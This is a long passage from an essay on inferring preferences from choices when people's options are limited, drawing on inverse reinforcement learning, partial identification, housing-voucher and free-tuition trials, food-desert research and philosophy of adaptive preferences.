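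In practice, a researcher has a finite number of records, so meeting the condition is not enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the demonstrators want to be in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The condition holds however small that effect is, but a reward function with the sign reversed, which favours state 0, explains the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. The reversed reward leads to poor choices in a third environment, where actions have a larger effect.

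They therefore use an angle to measure how different the environments are, which is zero when the condition fails. For small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the guaranteed limit on the error. In their grid tests, demonstrators in two environments faced wind from different directions. Stronger wind made the environments more different, and the estimated rewards worked better under new conditions. But the guarantees are loose, and under the softmax rule they weaken exponentially as people look further ahead.

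These theorems can account for poor odds. A learner that knew the true odds of admission to the college would recover the course's correct value of 3 instead of 0.3. The theorems can't account for a closed option in the same way, because they require every action to have a positive probability. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an environment where the course is closed supplies no equation for the course's value. To recover that value, the learner needs observations of the person in an environment where the course is open.

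*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example between these extremes, in which a person may take an action at most 75% of the time. The action's reward is 2 higher than the alternative's, so without the limit they would take it 88% of the time. With the limit, they take it 75% of the time, and would do the same if the difference were 20. A learner that ignores the limit infers a difference of 1.1, while one that knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

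We learn less about how much someone values an action when its limit $c$ is tighter. If someone always reaches the limit, the value they place on the action minus the value they place on the alternative is at least $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. This lower bound is −2.2 for a limit of 10% and −4.6 for a limit of 1%. It falls to negative infinity as the limit approaches zero, so a completely closed option gives no bound.

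### Reporting a range

A lower bound of this kind is a simple case of partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the approach as finding every value that could have produced the data under the stated assumptions. Researchers begin with the data and very weak assumptions, then add stronger ones and report how much each narrows the range. The range may narrow to a single value, but the method doesn't aim for that.

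In the town, 33% of people take the course each year. Suppose we want to know how many would take it if everyone could. If we know only that at most half the town lacks access, the answer is between 33%, if nobody else wants the course, and 83%, if half the town lacks access and all of them would enrol. If we also assume that people without access are no keener than people with it, the upper limit falls to 67%. If we assume that exactly half lack access and that both halves have the same tastes, the answer is 67%. This last answer is the most precise and relies most on assumptions about tastes.

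Barseghyan and colleagues applied the approach to 111,890 American households that bought collision insurance for their cars. The insurer offered five deductibles: $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. The researchers didn't know which of these each household had considered. They assumed only that it had considered at least three, and they let which ones it considered depend on its tastes in any way.

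Even the weak assumption that at most two deductibles were missing implies that each household's choice was among its three best. The share of households choosing the $1,000 deductible, for example, can't be larger than the share that ranks it in the top three. Every group of one or two deductibles gives a similar inequality, and the researchers kept every distribution of risk aversion that satisfied all of them.

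The table shows how much a household with average risk aversion would pay, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

| Assumption about the deductibles considered | Extra payment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| At least three, in any pattern | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with a separate chance of including each deductible | $211 to $216 |

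The two ranges don't overlap, although both come from the same data. They are narrow because the researcher specified how the hidden sets arise. The specification in which all sets of the same size are equally likely doesn't fit the data.

By further assuming that the number of deductibles a household considers doesn't depend on its risk aversion, the researchers could also estimate how many households had limited sets. At most 24% of households made choices that fit a model in which they considered all five deductibles. Explaining the choices of the other households, at least 76%, requires limited sets.

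Much of the evidence comes from the $200 deductible. Moving from $100 to $200 lowers the premium by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250, but it adds $100 to what the household pays after an accident, while the second move adds only $50. So if the first move is worth making, the second is an even better deal, and almost nobody should stop at $200. But 15.2% of households chose $200, more than the 14.8% who chose either $100 or $250. Random mistakes don't explain this, because in the usual models with random choice, $100 and $250 together would be more popular than $200. The pattern makes sense if some households never considered whichever of $100 and $250 was better for them.

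The other evidence comes from prices and accident risk. Households with higher premiums and fewer expected accidents should have chosen high deductibles more often, but in many comparisons they didn't.

The figure of 76% still depends on a theory of how people value insurance. Barseghyan and colleagues assume that households weigh each outcome by its probability and care only about their final wealth. A household that picked the $200 deductible because it seemed a sensible middle amount would count as having a limited set, even if it had looked at all five options. We also can't tell from the figure which households had limited sets or why. A sales agent may not have mentioned a deductible, or the household may not have been able to afford the premium.

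### Finding constraints that aren't there

The insurance study could therefore misclassify an unusual preference as a missing option. The same error appeared in simulations by Chib and Shimizu and by Shah and colleagues, whose methods treated some open options as closed. The reverse error, treating a missing option as a preference, produces a low-aspiration type.

A lasting difference in taste can cause the error on a much larger scale. Suppose everyone in the town can take the course, but half the people value it at 3 and half at −1. The second half take it 3.5% of the time, and 70% of them never take it in ten years. Now fit a model in which everyone has the same tastes but some people lack the course. With plenty of data, the best fit has 35% of the town without access and everyone valuing the course at about 2.5. In fact, everyone has access, and half the town prefers either job to the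 course.

However, about 13% of the town took the course exactly once in ten years, while the fitted model predicts only 0.3%. This mismatch is a warning sign. People who dislike the course still take it occasionally, but people who can't take it never do, so a large number of people who rarely take it suggests dislike. The sign weakens as the dislike grows. If the second half valued the course at −3, only 2% of the town would have taken it exactly once.

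Models that sort people by decision rule can make a similar mistake. Suppose a model has two rules, one that gives price a weight of 1 and one that ignores price. Someone whose actual weight is 0.2 picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical courses 55% of the time when the prices differ by one unit. After 20 such choices, a typical record is about four times as probable under the rule that ignores price as under the other, so the model would probably conclude that this person ignores price. Adding a rule with a weight of 0.2 would let the model describe this person correctly, but the typical record is only about 10% more probable under that rule than under the one that ignores price, so 20 choices are far too few to tell a weak preference from none.

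### A procedure for the learner

The tests can be put in order, starting with those that need the fewest assumptions:

1. For each person and period, mark every option as open, closed or unknown. A choice or a recorded offer shows that an option was open. A rule that excluded the person shows that it was closed. Don't mark an option as open because someone else in the cluster took it.
2. For each unknown option, calculate how likely the person's record would be if the option had been open, using a high, a middling and a low value for it. If the record is reasonably likely even with the high value, the absence of the option is no evidence of anything yet.
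3. Compare people's odds among the options that all of them had. If the odds differ, look for differences in taste, cost or consistency, and check whether any of the options lead to later opportunities. If the odds are equal, keep both explanations.
4. Look for a change that affected options but not tastes, or the reverse, and write down why it should have left the other alone. If prices changed, check whether the responses were symmetric, but don't treat symmetry as proof that everyone had every option.
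5. If there are at least three choices per person from a period when options were stable, fit one model in which tastes vary, one in which options vary and one in which both do. Compare their predictions for people who took an option only once or twice.
6. If people with the same rewards appear in several environments, check Rolland and colleagues' condition and how different the environments are. Leave out any environment where the option was closed when estimating how much people want it.
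7. If more than one explanation still fits, report each with its prediction. For the people in the town who never take the course, the report might be: "If the college drops its entry rule, 0.5% of this group will enrol each year if they dislike the course as much as the fitted reward suggests, and 67% will enrol if they have the same tastes as everyone else. Their past choices can't tell us which." The report should also name an observation that would decide the matter, such as what a few of them do once the college agrees to admit them.

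## Experiments that gave people the missing option

We can't tell from past choices whether the people in the town who never take the course would enrol if the college let them in, but researchers could find out by picking some of them at random and getting the college to admit them. Those admitted and the rest would have the same mix of tastes, so a difference in what they do must come from the experiment. The remaining worry, as with other exclusion restrictions, is that the experiment changed something besides the option.

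Economists have studied four gaps between richer and poorer Americans: where they live, which colleges they apply to, which schools they pick for their children and what they eat. In some studies the economists changed what people could get, and in others they studied what happened when something else changed it. In all four cases, a learner that lets only rewards vary between people would infer that poorer people care less about the better option.

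### Families with housing vouchers

In the United States, a housing voucher pays much of a low-income family's rent in any suitable home whose landlord will accept it. In Seattle and the surrounding King County, 76% of families with vouchers lived in neighbourhoods with below-median upward mobility, where children from poor families tend to earn less as adults. Many better neighbourhoods nearby had similar rents. The families may have preferred to be near relatives or work, or they may have been unable to get a home anywhere else.

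Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Creating Moves to Opportunity* with 425 families who had a child under 15 and were about to receive a housing voucher. Roughly half got only the usual briefing. The others also got a "navigator", who spent about six hours on each family. Navigators helped with applications and bad credit records, found landlords willing to rent to them in high-opportunity areas (roughly the top third for upward mobility), and could pay deposits and fees. Both groups could use their vouchers anywhere in the housing authority's area.

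With the extra help, 53.2% of families moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15.4% without it. About 87% of each group found a home somewhere, so the help changed where families lived but not whether they used the voucher.

A learner using the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1 would infer from the families without help that moving to a high-opportunity area is worth 1.7 less to them than not doing so. It would infer a value 0.1 higher than not moving there if it used the families with help instead. Given several years of addresses, a clustering algorithm would probably place most of the unhelped families in a type that avoids high-opportunity areas, since 78% of those still in the voucher programme were living elsewhere three years later. Bergman and colleagues point to a similar result in economics, where earlier models that left out barriers to finding a home implied that poorer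 families strongly prefer poorer areas.

The trial also puts a lower limit on the share of families such a type would misdescribe. Without help, 84.6% of families didn't move to a high-opportunity area, and help reduced this share by 37.8 percentage points. So, sampling error aside, at least about 45% of the families who wouldn't have moved to such an area without help did so with it.

Most families do seem to have cared which kind of area they lived in. If they had been nearly indifferent, so that a little help was enough to tip them, a cash incentive should have tipped them too, but it had little effect in a second trial. The helped families also seemed happier after moving. In interviews with 130 families who had found homes, 64.2% of the helped group were very satisfied with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5% of the others, though that difference could just about be chance ($p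 = 0.066$). The moves also lasted. The gap between the groups was 44 points when families first signed a lease and still 36 points three years later, although navigators stopped contacting families two weeks after they moved in.

The navigators may have changed what families wanted. They told parents about children's prospects in different areas, and 31% of the helped families interviewed after moving to a high-opportunity area said that the programme had made them keener to go. A survey before the trial had identified 119 families who didn't feel good about moving to such an area. Among these families, 9.1% of those without help moved to one, compared with 53.4% of those with it. Among the 302 families who did feel good about the idea, the figures were 17.9% and 53.4%. Families' earlier answers therefore partly predicted whether they would move without help, but not whether they would move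 with it. The help may have changed the reluctant families' minds, or they may have been reluctant because they expected every landlord there to turn them down.

### One barrier at a time

The second trial tested the parts of the programme separately. It had 287 families in four groups, one of which got only the usual briefing. For each of the other three groups, the table shows the increase in the share of families moving to a high-opportunity area.

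| Help offered | Rise in moves, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Information and money | 8.9 |
| Information, money and limited help with the search | 13.8 |
| The full programme | 40.8 |

The first figure is not statistically different from zero, even though these families had learned which areas were better for their children and the money averaged $1,090 per move to one, nearly a month's income. If the trial had stopped there, we might have concluded that the families could afford to move and preferred to stay where they were, which the last row shows would have been wrong for many of them.

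Removing one constraint reveals only the people held back by that constraint alone. Suppose 100 people in the town want the course but don't take it. Seventy lack both transport to the college and the school certificate it requires, 20 lack only the transport, and 10 lack only the certificate. A new bus would bring in 20 people, dropping the certificate requirement would bring in 10, and doing both would bring in all 100. A researcher who ran the two trials separately and added up the results would find 30 people who wanted the course and might conclude that the other 70 were uninterested.

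In Seattle, the barriers that mattered were hard to see in records of addresses and rents. Among the families who received help and were interviewed after moving to a high-opportunity area, 73% said navigators had made the search simpler or less overwhelming, and 61% said a navigator had negotiated with a landlord for them. Fewer than 3% described the programme as a way to learn that better areas existed. A list of the obvious constraints (rent, deposit, distance and knowledge) would have left out much of what was stopping these families.

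The US housing department is now running a similar programme in eight other areas. *Rapid Cycle Evaluation Report* (Lubell, Gubits and colleagues, 2024) gives early results for 596 families. Within a year of joining the study, 23.7% of families offered the programme had moved to an opportunity area, compared with 4.1% of families without it. The effect is about half as large as in Seattle, but it suggests that the Seattle result was not due only to local conditions.

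We can't conclude that the remaining 76% like where they live. The trial includes families who already had a voucher and therefore often a home, and a search can take six months or more. Lubell and colleagues also report that poor credit, landlords who refuse vouchers and a shortage of affordable homes still made moving harder. They call the results preliminary because most of these families joined while the local programmes were still learning how to deliver the services. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (2026), a long-term follow-up of the Seattle families will run until September 2028.

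### The same aid, promised earlier

The housing trials gave families help they would otherwise have lacked, whereas a trial at the University of Michigan offered low-income students no more aid than they could already expect. The university already covered these students' full financial need, but they found out what they would pay only after applying and getting in. Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the Gap*, tested the effect of guaranteeing students free tuition before they applied, through an offer called the HAIL scholarship.

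The students attended Michigan public schools, qualified for subsidised school meals and had strong grades and test scores. At randomly chosen schools, students received a packet with the guarantee, their parents received a letter and their principals received a list of eligible students. Students at the other schools got the university's ordinary mailings, which mentioned generous scholarships but promised nothing definite. The guarantee raised the share who applied from 26% to 68% and the share who enrolled from 12% to 27%.

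A reward-only learner trained on the students without the guarantee would infer that most of them would rather not go to the University of Michigan. It is unclear whether these students were missing an option, since anyone could apply and the expected price was the same for both groups, but they lacked certainty about the price. Dynarski and colleagues suggest that uncertainty, giving too much weight to immediate costs, and a strong dislike of losses all matter in these decisions.

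Some of that is arguably taste. Burland, Dynarski and colleagues found in a later trial that an offer of free tuition that required proof of need had a much smaller effect on applications and none on enrolment. Both offers promised free tuition, so a friendly letter from a famous university is unlikely to explain the difference. A learner whose features included whether the price was guaranteed could model these students quite accurately as disliking financial risk, but without that feature it would model them as disliking the university. Even the dislike of risk may come partly from having fewer options, because a family with no savings has more to fear from an unexpected bill.

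Sending students information has had mixed results. The economists Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner had earlier mailed high-achieving, low-income students information about colleges and their real costs, along with application fee waivers, and found that more of them went to selective colleges. The College Board, which runs the SAT, later sent similar material to far more students, and it made almost no difference to where they enrolled. HAIL shows that students like these can respond strongly to a promise, even when the comparison group is already getting leaflets about scholarships. Someone who saw only the College Board trial might instead conclude that these students preferred less selective colleges.

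The guarantee's effect also varies over time. The Hechinger Report's *Study finds guaranteed free tuition lures low income students* describes a 2019 experiment in which the guarantee raised enrolment by 9 percentage points, down from 15 in the first experiment. By then, more students in the comparison group were applying and enrolling, which Dynarski attributes to greater awareness of financial aid among low-income families. A reward function fitted to the earlier students would have predicted too little enrolment among the later ones, even if both groups wanted the same things.

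*Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) followed the students from the first trial through college and found that the guarantee changed where they enrolled but not whether they enrolled. Most of the students whose choice it changed would otherwise have attended a less selective four-year college, so we can learn little from HAIL about school leavers who never apply anywhere. What we infer also depends heavily on the list of actions. If the data recorded only whether someone went to college, the guarantee would seem to have had no effect, and we might wrongly conclude that these students already had every option they wanted.

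Lack of ability is unlikely to explain why so few had applied. About 61% of the students who enrolled at a University of Michigan campus because of the guarantee earned a degree from a college as selective as the university's main campus. Burland and colleagues estimate that only 5% would have done so without the guarantee.

### What parents knew about schools

Researchers have also found something close to a low-aspiration type among parents. In *Preferences, Information, and Parental Choice Behavior in Public School Choice*, Hastings, Van Weelden and Weinstein describe growing evidence that low-income parents give less weight to academic quality when they choose a school, but say there is little evidence about why. One possible reason is that these parents have poor information. The researchers tested this in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina by giving parents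 a simple sheet of schools' average test scores, in some cases with the odds of getting in.

A parent who doesn't know schools' scores can look like a parent who doesn't care about them. Suppose a parent values a one-point difference in school quality at 2, and one of two otherwise identical schools is a point better. Under the softmax rule with $\beta$ at 1, a parent who knows this chooses the better school with a probability of 88%. If the parent believes the difference is only a quarter of a point, the probability is 62%. A learner that assumes everybody knows the true scores will estimate the second parent's weight on quality as 0.5 instead of 2. With enough choices from each parent, a clustering algorithm would put informed and uninformed parents in separate groups, and the uninformed group would appear to care a quarter as much about school quality.

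Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, report two experiments in the same district. Parents who received the information were significantly more likely to choose higher-performing schools, so the weight they seemed to give academic quality had depended on what they knew. Children who attended a higher-scoring school as a result got better test scores.

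This is good evidence against a fixed lack of interest. But parents given a sheet that lists test scores and little else may conclude that they ought to care about scores. In that case, the experiment changed both their information and their priorities, and we can't tell how much of the response came from each.

Parents with high-scoring schools nearby were also more likely to choose a higher-scoring school where their child had no guaranteed place. Better information may not change the choice of a family with no good school within reach. An experiment in a district full of such families could find no response, and that result would reflect the lack of good schools more than the parents' preferences.

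### New supermarkets, much the same food

Richer Americans eat more healthily than poorer ones. One popular explanation is that many poor people live in "food deserts", neighbourhoods without a supermarket that sells a good range of healthy food. If this explanation is right, a missing option causes much of the gap, and new supermarkets should narrow it.

Low-income households mostly don't switch to healthier food when they gain access to it. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2018) looked at what households bought when a supermarket opened nearby and when they moved to a healthier neighbourhood. They also compared households with the same shops around them. In none of these analyses did neighbourhood meaningfully explain the gap in healthy eating between low- and high-income households. They then fitted a model of demand and simulated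 giving low-income households the same products and prices as high-income households. This shrank the gap by 9%, and differences in demand accounted for the other 91%.

The main reason is that the option was rarely missing. MSI's *Research Recap*, which summarises an early version of the study, explains that people who shopped at the new supermarkets had mostly switched from other supermarkets, so their gain was a shorter trip.

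This is a serious counterexample to the idea that poorer people's choices usually reflect a lack of options. The idea was plausible, since maps showed that the shops weren't there. A learner built on the assumption that everyone has the same tastes and that people in food deserts can't get healthy food would have predicted a large change in their diets whenever a supermarket opened, while one that let only rewards vary would have correctly predicted almost no change. People's receipts from supermarkets further away showed that they could already buy healthy food.

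Unlike HAIL and the Seattle programme, the study isn't a randomised trial, because supermarket chains choose where to open and families choose when to move. But none of its different comparisons shows a large effect, and it would be an odd coincidence if one were hidden in all of them.

### What demand can include

The 91% is a difference in demand, which includes everything that makes low-income households buy different food when the products and prices are the same. Some of it is probably taste, but a reward-only learner would attribute all of it to what people want, even though there are at least four other possible causes.

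People may not know which foods are healthier, or by how much. An experiment like the one in Charlotte could test this by giving shoppers simple nutrition information. If their purchases changed, their earlier demand would have partly reflected what they didn't know.

A parent with two jobs may like fresh vegetables but have no time to cook them. The vegetables are in the shop and affordable, so a shopping record will show them as an option the parent turned down. Researchers could test whether lack of time is the reason by offering healthy ready-made meals at the price of the ingredients.

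Income can also matter when prices are equal. The simulation gave poorer households the prices that richer households face, but not the same incomes. A family on a tight budget may avoid food that the children might refuse, because it can't afford to replace the meal.

Habit can also delay a response, since people who have cooked the same dishes for twenty years won't change them the week a supermarket opens. Suppose better access would eventually close a gap completely, but habit limits the change to 10% of the remaining gap each year. The gap would shrink by 10% after one year, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Researchers who stopped after a year could easily mistake this for no effect. Those who find no response should therefore say how long they waited and how large a yearly change their data could have missed. Early results can also show an effect that doesn't last. The HAIL guarantee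 raised the share of students with a bachelor's degree after four years by 4 percentage points, but after six years there was no difference.

In the published version of the food study, Allcott and colleagues predict that subsidising healthy food for low-income households could eliminate the gap for about 15% of the budget of the main US food assistance programme. If that is right, poorer households would eat quite differently if healthy food were cheaper. But the prediction doesn't explain why they eat as they do now, because a subsidy could work by outweighing a dislike, paying for convenience or loosening a tight budget.

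So we can attribute food choices to taste only after every other explanation has failed, and no one has tested all the others. I still wouldn't assume that whatever is unexplained reflects a hidden constraint. Someone who says the real barrier must be time or knowledge, not access to supermarkets, should be able to name an experiment that would change their mind.

### Presuming either cause

The housing and college trials reported the share of people who took an option with and without the offer, so the same calculation can be done for each. The fitted values are what a softmax learner would infer with $\beta$ at 1. The last column is a lower bound, ignoring sampling error, on the share of people who would take the option with the offer but not without it.

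| Trial and outcome | Without the offer | With it | Fitted values | Smallest share who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle and King County: moved to a high-opportunity area | 15.4% | 53.2% | −1.7 and 0.1 | 45% |
| Eight other areas: moved within a year | 4.1% | 23.7% | −3.2 and −1.2 | 20% |
| HAIL: applied | 26% | 68% | −1.0 and 0.8 | 57% |
| HAIL: enrolled | 12% | 27% | −2.0 and −1.0 | 17% |

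We would have been wrong about a large share of these people if we had assumed they were following their tastes. But in every trial, many people still didn't take the option. In Seattle, 46.8% of the families with a navigator didn't move to a high-opportunity area, and 32% of the students guaranteed free tuition didn't apply. Some of them surely preferred something else. So neither preference nor lack of access explains everyone who went without the option.

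We also can't estimate how common each cause is from these four cases, three of which point to missing options and one to tastes. There are too few of them, and researchers pick barriers to study that they already suspect.

What was known about each option beforehand is a better guide. Before the Seattle trial, more than 70% of the families said they were willing to move to at least one named part of the region with many high-opportunity neighbourhoods, but only 29% thought they could easily pay for a move. This gave good reason to suspect a barrier. For food, shopping records already showed people buying from supermarkets, so there was good reason to doubt that a barrier was keeping them away.

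The same household can be constrained in one choice and follow its tastes in another. A mother in Seattle may be unable to get a flat in the neighbourhood she wants but able to buy the vegetables she leaves on the shelf. A reward-only mixture would correctly attribute the missing vegetables to her tastes, but would wrongly attribute where she lives to them too. A model that let only constraints vary would make the opposite error, treating the vegetables as unavailable to her. A presumption about tastes or options therefore has to be made for each option, not for each person.

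## When a lack of options has changed what people want

In the town with the training course, the people whom the college won't admit keep valuing the course at 3, however many years they go without it. But real people's wants may adapt. A woman whom the college has refused since she was 18 may value the course at 0 by the time she is 40. A reward type that gives the course a low value would then describe her correctly, but she has that value only because of the college's rule, so we can't sort her into either a taste group or a constraint group.

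### The fox and the grapes

The best-known account of such adaptive preferences is Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fable to argue against the kind of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him on the grounds that he doesn't want them.

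LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains that Elster is describing an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster objects to how the preference formed, and his objection would hold even if grapes were bad for foxes.

A low-aspiration type fitted to the fox would describe his present want accurately but omit how it formed. If someone lowered the branch, it would even predict his behavior correctly for a while. But the fox still likes sweet fruit and is wrong about these grapes. If a learner's only feature is sweetness and it assumes he knows how sweet the grapes are, it will infer that he dislikes sweet things and wrongly predict that he would turn down a ripe fig. Tasting one grape could change his mind, but not if he had really lost his appetite for sweetness.

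### Contentment as a measure

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are less concerned with how a want came about than with the deprivation it can hide. Both defend the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. Sen writes that someone ill-fed, unsheltered and sick can still score highly on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum lists capabilities she thinks everyone should have, and when people don't want some of them, she regards their wants as deformed by injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit.

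*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* discusses young people who had rejected higher education, and contrasts Elster's after-the-fact rationalisation with the self-abnegation that worries Sen and Nussbaum. A school leaver who decides that degrees are worthless is rationalising, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Another may show self-abnegation by thinking that degrees are excellent but not for someone like him.

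On this view, the weights inferred for a low-aspiration type could all be correct and still be a poor measure of how well its members are doing. People who want little are easy to satisfy, so a high score for satisfied wants may only mean that they have learned to want less because they were deprived.

The LibreTexts chapter reports work by Tania Burchardt on people born in Britain in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, whether they did so depended strongly on past deprivation. Burchardt found evidence of adaptation here, but some of those counted as "able" to stay may have had little choice, such as those who had a school place but whose families needed another wage. The chapter also quotes David Clark, who reviewed the evidence from poorer countries and found only limited support for widespread adaptation.

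### Bargains under constraint

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist but thinks outsiders often see them where there are none. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we don't think the person would have formed it in better conditions.

She also describes three ways to get the diagnosis wrong. An observer may mistake an obstacle in someone's circumstances for a psychological one, misread a trade-off between two things the person values, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Suppose a mother turns down the training course because the classes clash with the shifts that pay her rent. She wants both the course and the flat, and sensibly chooses to keep the flat. If the reward-only learner fitted a low-aspiration type to her choices,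 it would mistake this trade-off for a lack of interest in the course. An observer who called her preference adaptive would make the same mistake.

Even when a lack of options has changed what someone wants, the change may not be regrettable. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many wants other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to decide which ones are. Someone who couldn't afford to train as a doctor, became a carpenter and now wouldn't switch has an adaptive preference in the broad sense. If she endorses it on reflection, a reward type that values carpentry above medicine represents what she wants and needs no correction.

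These two tests can conflict. Suppose a woman always eats last in her family, goes short of food, and says on reflection that this is right. Her want conflicts with her basic flourishing, so it may well be adaptive by Khader's definition, but it seems to pass Bruckner's test. If we overrule her, we treat her considered judgement as a symptom of her deprivation, which is disrespectful if she understands her situation better than we do. But the deprivation that shaped her want may also have shaped her judgement of it. I find Bruckner's test more convincing for the carpenter than for this woman, mainly because the carpenter has had a good life to judge from and this woman may never have had enough to eat.

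### Same preferences, less money

Dalton, Ghosal and Mani (2016), in *Poverty and Aspirations Failure*, show how low aspirations could result from poverty even if poor people are no different from rich people. In their model, everyone has the same utility function:

$$u = b(W) + v\!\left(\frac{W-g}{W}\right) - c(e)$$

$W$ is the wealth a person ends up with, $g$ is the wealth they aspire to, and $e$ is their effort, between 0 and 1. The function $b$ is the benefit of wealth, and $c$ is the cost of effort. The middle term, $v$, is the satisfaction or disappointment of ending up above or below the aspiration. Final wealth is $W = (1+e)W_0$, where $W_0$ is starting wealth, so full effort doubles a person's starting wealth. The same effort therefore adds less wealth for a poor person, which represents poor people's worse access to credit, useful contacts and information.

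Everyone also has the same bias. They know that a higher aspiration $g$ makes them work harder, but overlook that their results will change $g$, so they treat it as fixed when they choose how hard to work. Afterwards, $g$ moves to whatever they achieved, and the process settles when aspiration and outcome match.

In the simplest version, people either make full effort or none. The net gain from effort, leaving aspirations aside, is

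$$G(W_0) = b(2W_0) - b(W_0) - c$$

and it rises with starting wealth. If meeting an aspiration exactly adds nothing ($v(0)=0$), three conditions describe what happens:

- Low effort and low aspirations can sustain each other if $G \le -v(\tfrac12)$.
- High effort and high aspirations can sustain each other if $G \ge v(-1)$.
- Someone who understood how results reset aspirations would make the effort whenever $G \ge 0$.

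So if $v(\tfrac12)$ is negative, a person can get stuck making no effort over a range of wealth where effort is worthwhile. Dalton and colleagues call this a behavioural poverty trap.

As a made-up example, let the benefit of wealth be its square root, the cost of effort be 1, and $v(x) = 0.2x - x^2$. Suppose people's starting aspirations are spread evenly between their current wealth and twice that amount, for rich and poor alike.

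| Starting wealth | Net gain from effort | Better choice | Share who end up with low effort and low aspirations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.17 | No effort | 37% |
| 6 | 0.01 | Effort | 18% |
| 7 | 0.10 | Effort | 8% |
| 9 | 0.24 | Effort | 0% |

People with a wealth of 6 or 7 who end up at the bottom would be better off with higher aspirations, even without extra money. With higher aspirations, people with a wealth of 4 would work harder, but the gain wouldn't be worth the effort, so they need more wealth first.

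Dalton and colleagues claim that poverty makes the trap more likely when rich and poor people start with the same aspiration as a sum of money. That claim needs a further condition, because the same sum is a larger multiple of a poor person's wealth and so motivates that person more. In the example, a starting aspiration of 7.3 leads someone with a wealth of 6 to work, but not someone with a wealth of 7. The result does hold when aspirations are multiples of current wealth, as in the table.

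The other weakness is that the model requires $v(\tfrac12)$ to be negative. Someone who hoped only to keep the wealth they had, and then doubled it, must get less satisfaction from comparing their wealth with their target than if they had just met the target. Dalton and colleagues show that if doubling their wealth is a pleasant surprise instead, nobody gets stuck in a trap they would be better off leaving. I doubt that many people dislike exceeding their hopes. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that identical people can end up with different aspirations than to the claim that raising aspirations alone will make them better off.

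### Aspirations set by other people's incomes

Aspirations in that model depend only on a person's own results. In Genicot and Ray (2014), in *Aspirations and Inequality*, they also depend on what other people earn. A parent divides income between consumption, $c$, and investment that determines the child's wealth, $z$, to maximise

$$u(c) + w_0(z) + w_1\big(\max\{z-a,\,0\}\big) \qquad \text{with} \qquad a = \Psi(y, F)$$

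The parent values consumption and the child's wealth, and gets an extra reward when the child's wealth exceeds the aspiration $a$. The same rule $\Psi$ sets every parent's aspiration from their income $y$ and society's income distribution $F$.

An aspiration moderately above what a family has now encourages the parent to invest, because the extra reward is within reach. Once the aspiration passes a certain point, achieving it would cost too much, so the parent gives up on it and investment drops suddenly.

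Suppose parents aspire to the average of their own income and the mean income, and give up when that aspiration exceeds 1.7 times their own income. A parent earning 20 in a society with a mean of 40 aspires to 30, which is 1.5 times her income, and invests to reach it. If other people's success raises the mean to 60, she aspires to 40, twice her income, and gives up. Her income, options and utility function have not changed. But a mixture learner with records from before and after would probably move her from a type with a high weight on her child's future to one with a lower weight.

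The same mechanism can split a whole population. Genicot and Ray prove that when incomes can't grow without limit and the rule meets some mild conditions, any distribution in which every family keeps its income from one generation to the next has exactly two income levels. The poorer families have given up on their aspirations, while the richer ones have met theirs. A learner that omitted the aspiration term could easily infer two reward types from the groups' different saving, even though everyone has the same preferences.

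In Dalton and colleagues' trap, poor people aim too low, while in Genicot and Ray's model, poorer families aim too high to have any hope of succeeding. Genicot and Ray cite studies in France and the United States in which bringing low-income students' aspirations within reach made the students less likely to drop out of school. Records of low investment look the same either way, so assigning people to a low-aspiration type doesn't show whether to encourage them to aim higher. *Aspirations Failure and Formation in Rural Nepal* found that people's aspirations and their investment in the future were related in the way such theories predict, but this correlation doesn't show which came first.

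### What stays the same when circumstances change

In both models, the rule by which people form aspirations is stable, and it produces what they want at the moment. A clustering algorithm records these current wants and treats them as the stable trait.

Suppose the town's college drops its entry rule. The people the rule excluded had come to value the course at 0. Each year after the change, the value they place on the course rises by a quarter of the remaining gap to its original level of 3.

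| Explanation for never taking the course | Enrolment at first | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dislike (fitted reward of −3) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Missing option, wants unchanged | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Missing option, wants adapted | 9% | 49% | 63% |

Neither of the first two models can produce the third row, because both hold rewards fixed. A better model would give everyone the same rule for updating aspirations and treat each person's current aspiration as part of their state. Dalton and colleagues note that their solution is the resting point of such a process, in which people choose their effort, compare the result with their aspiration and adjust. But someone whose circumstances never change may have reached that point years ago, and researchers can learn almost nothing about the rule from records of the same behaviour every year. To fit the rule,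 they need records that span a change in people's circumstances.

### Village councils led by women

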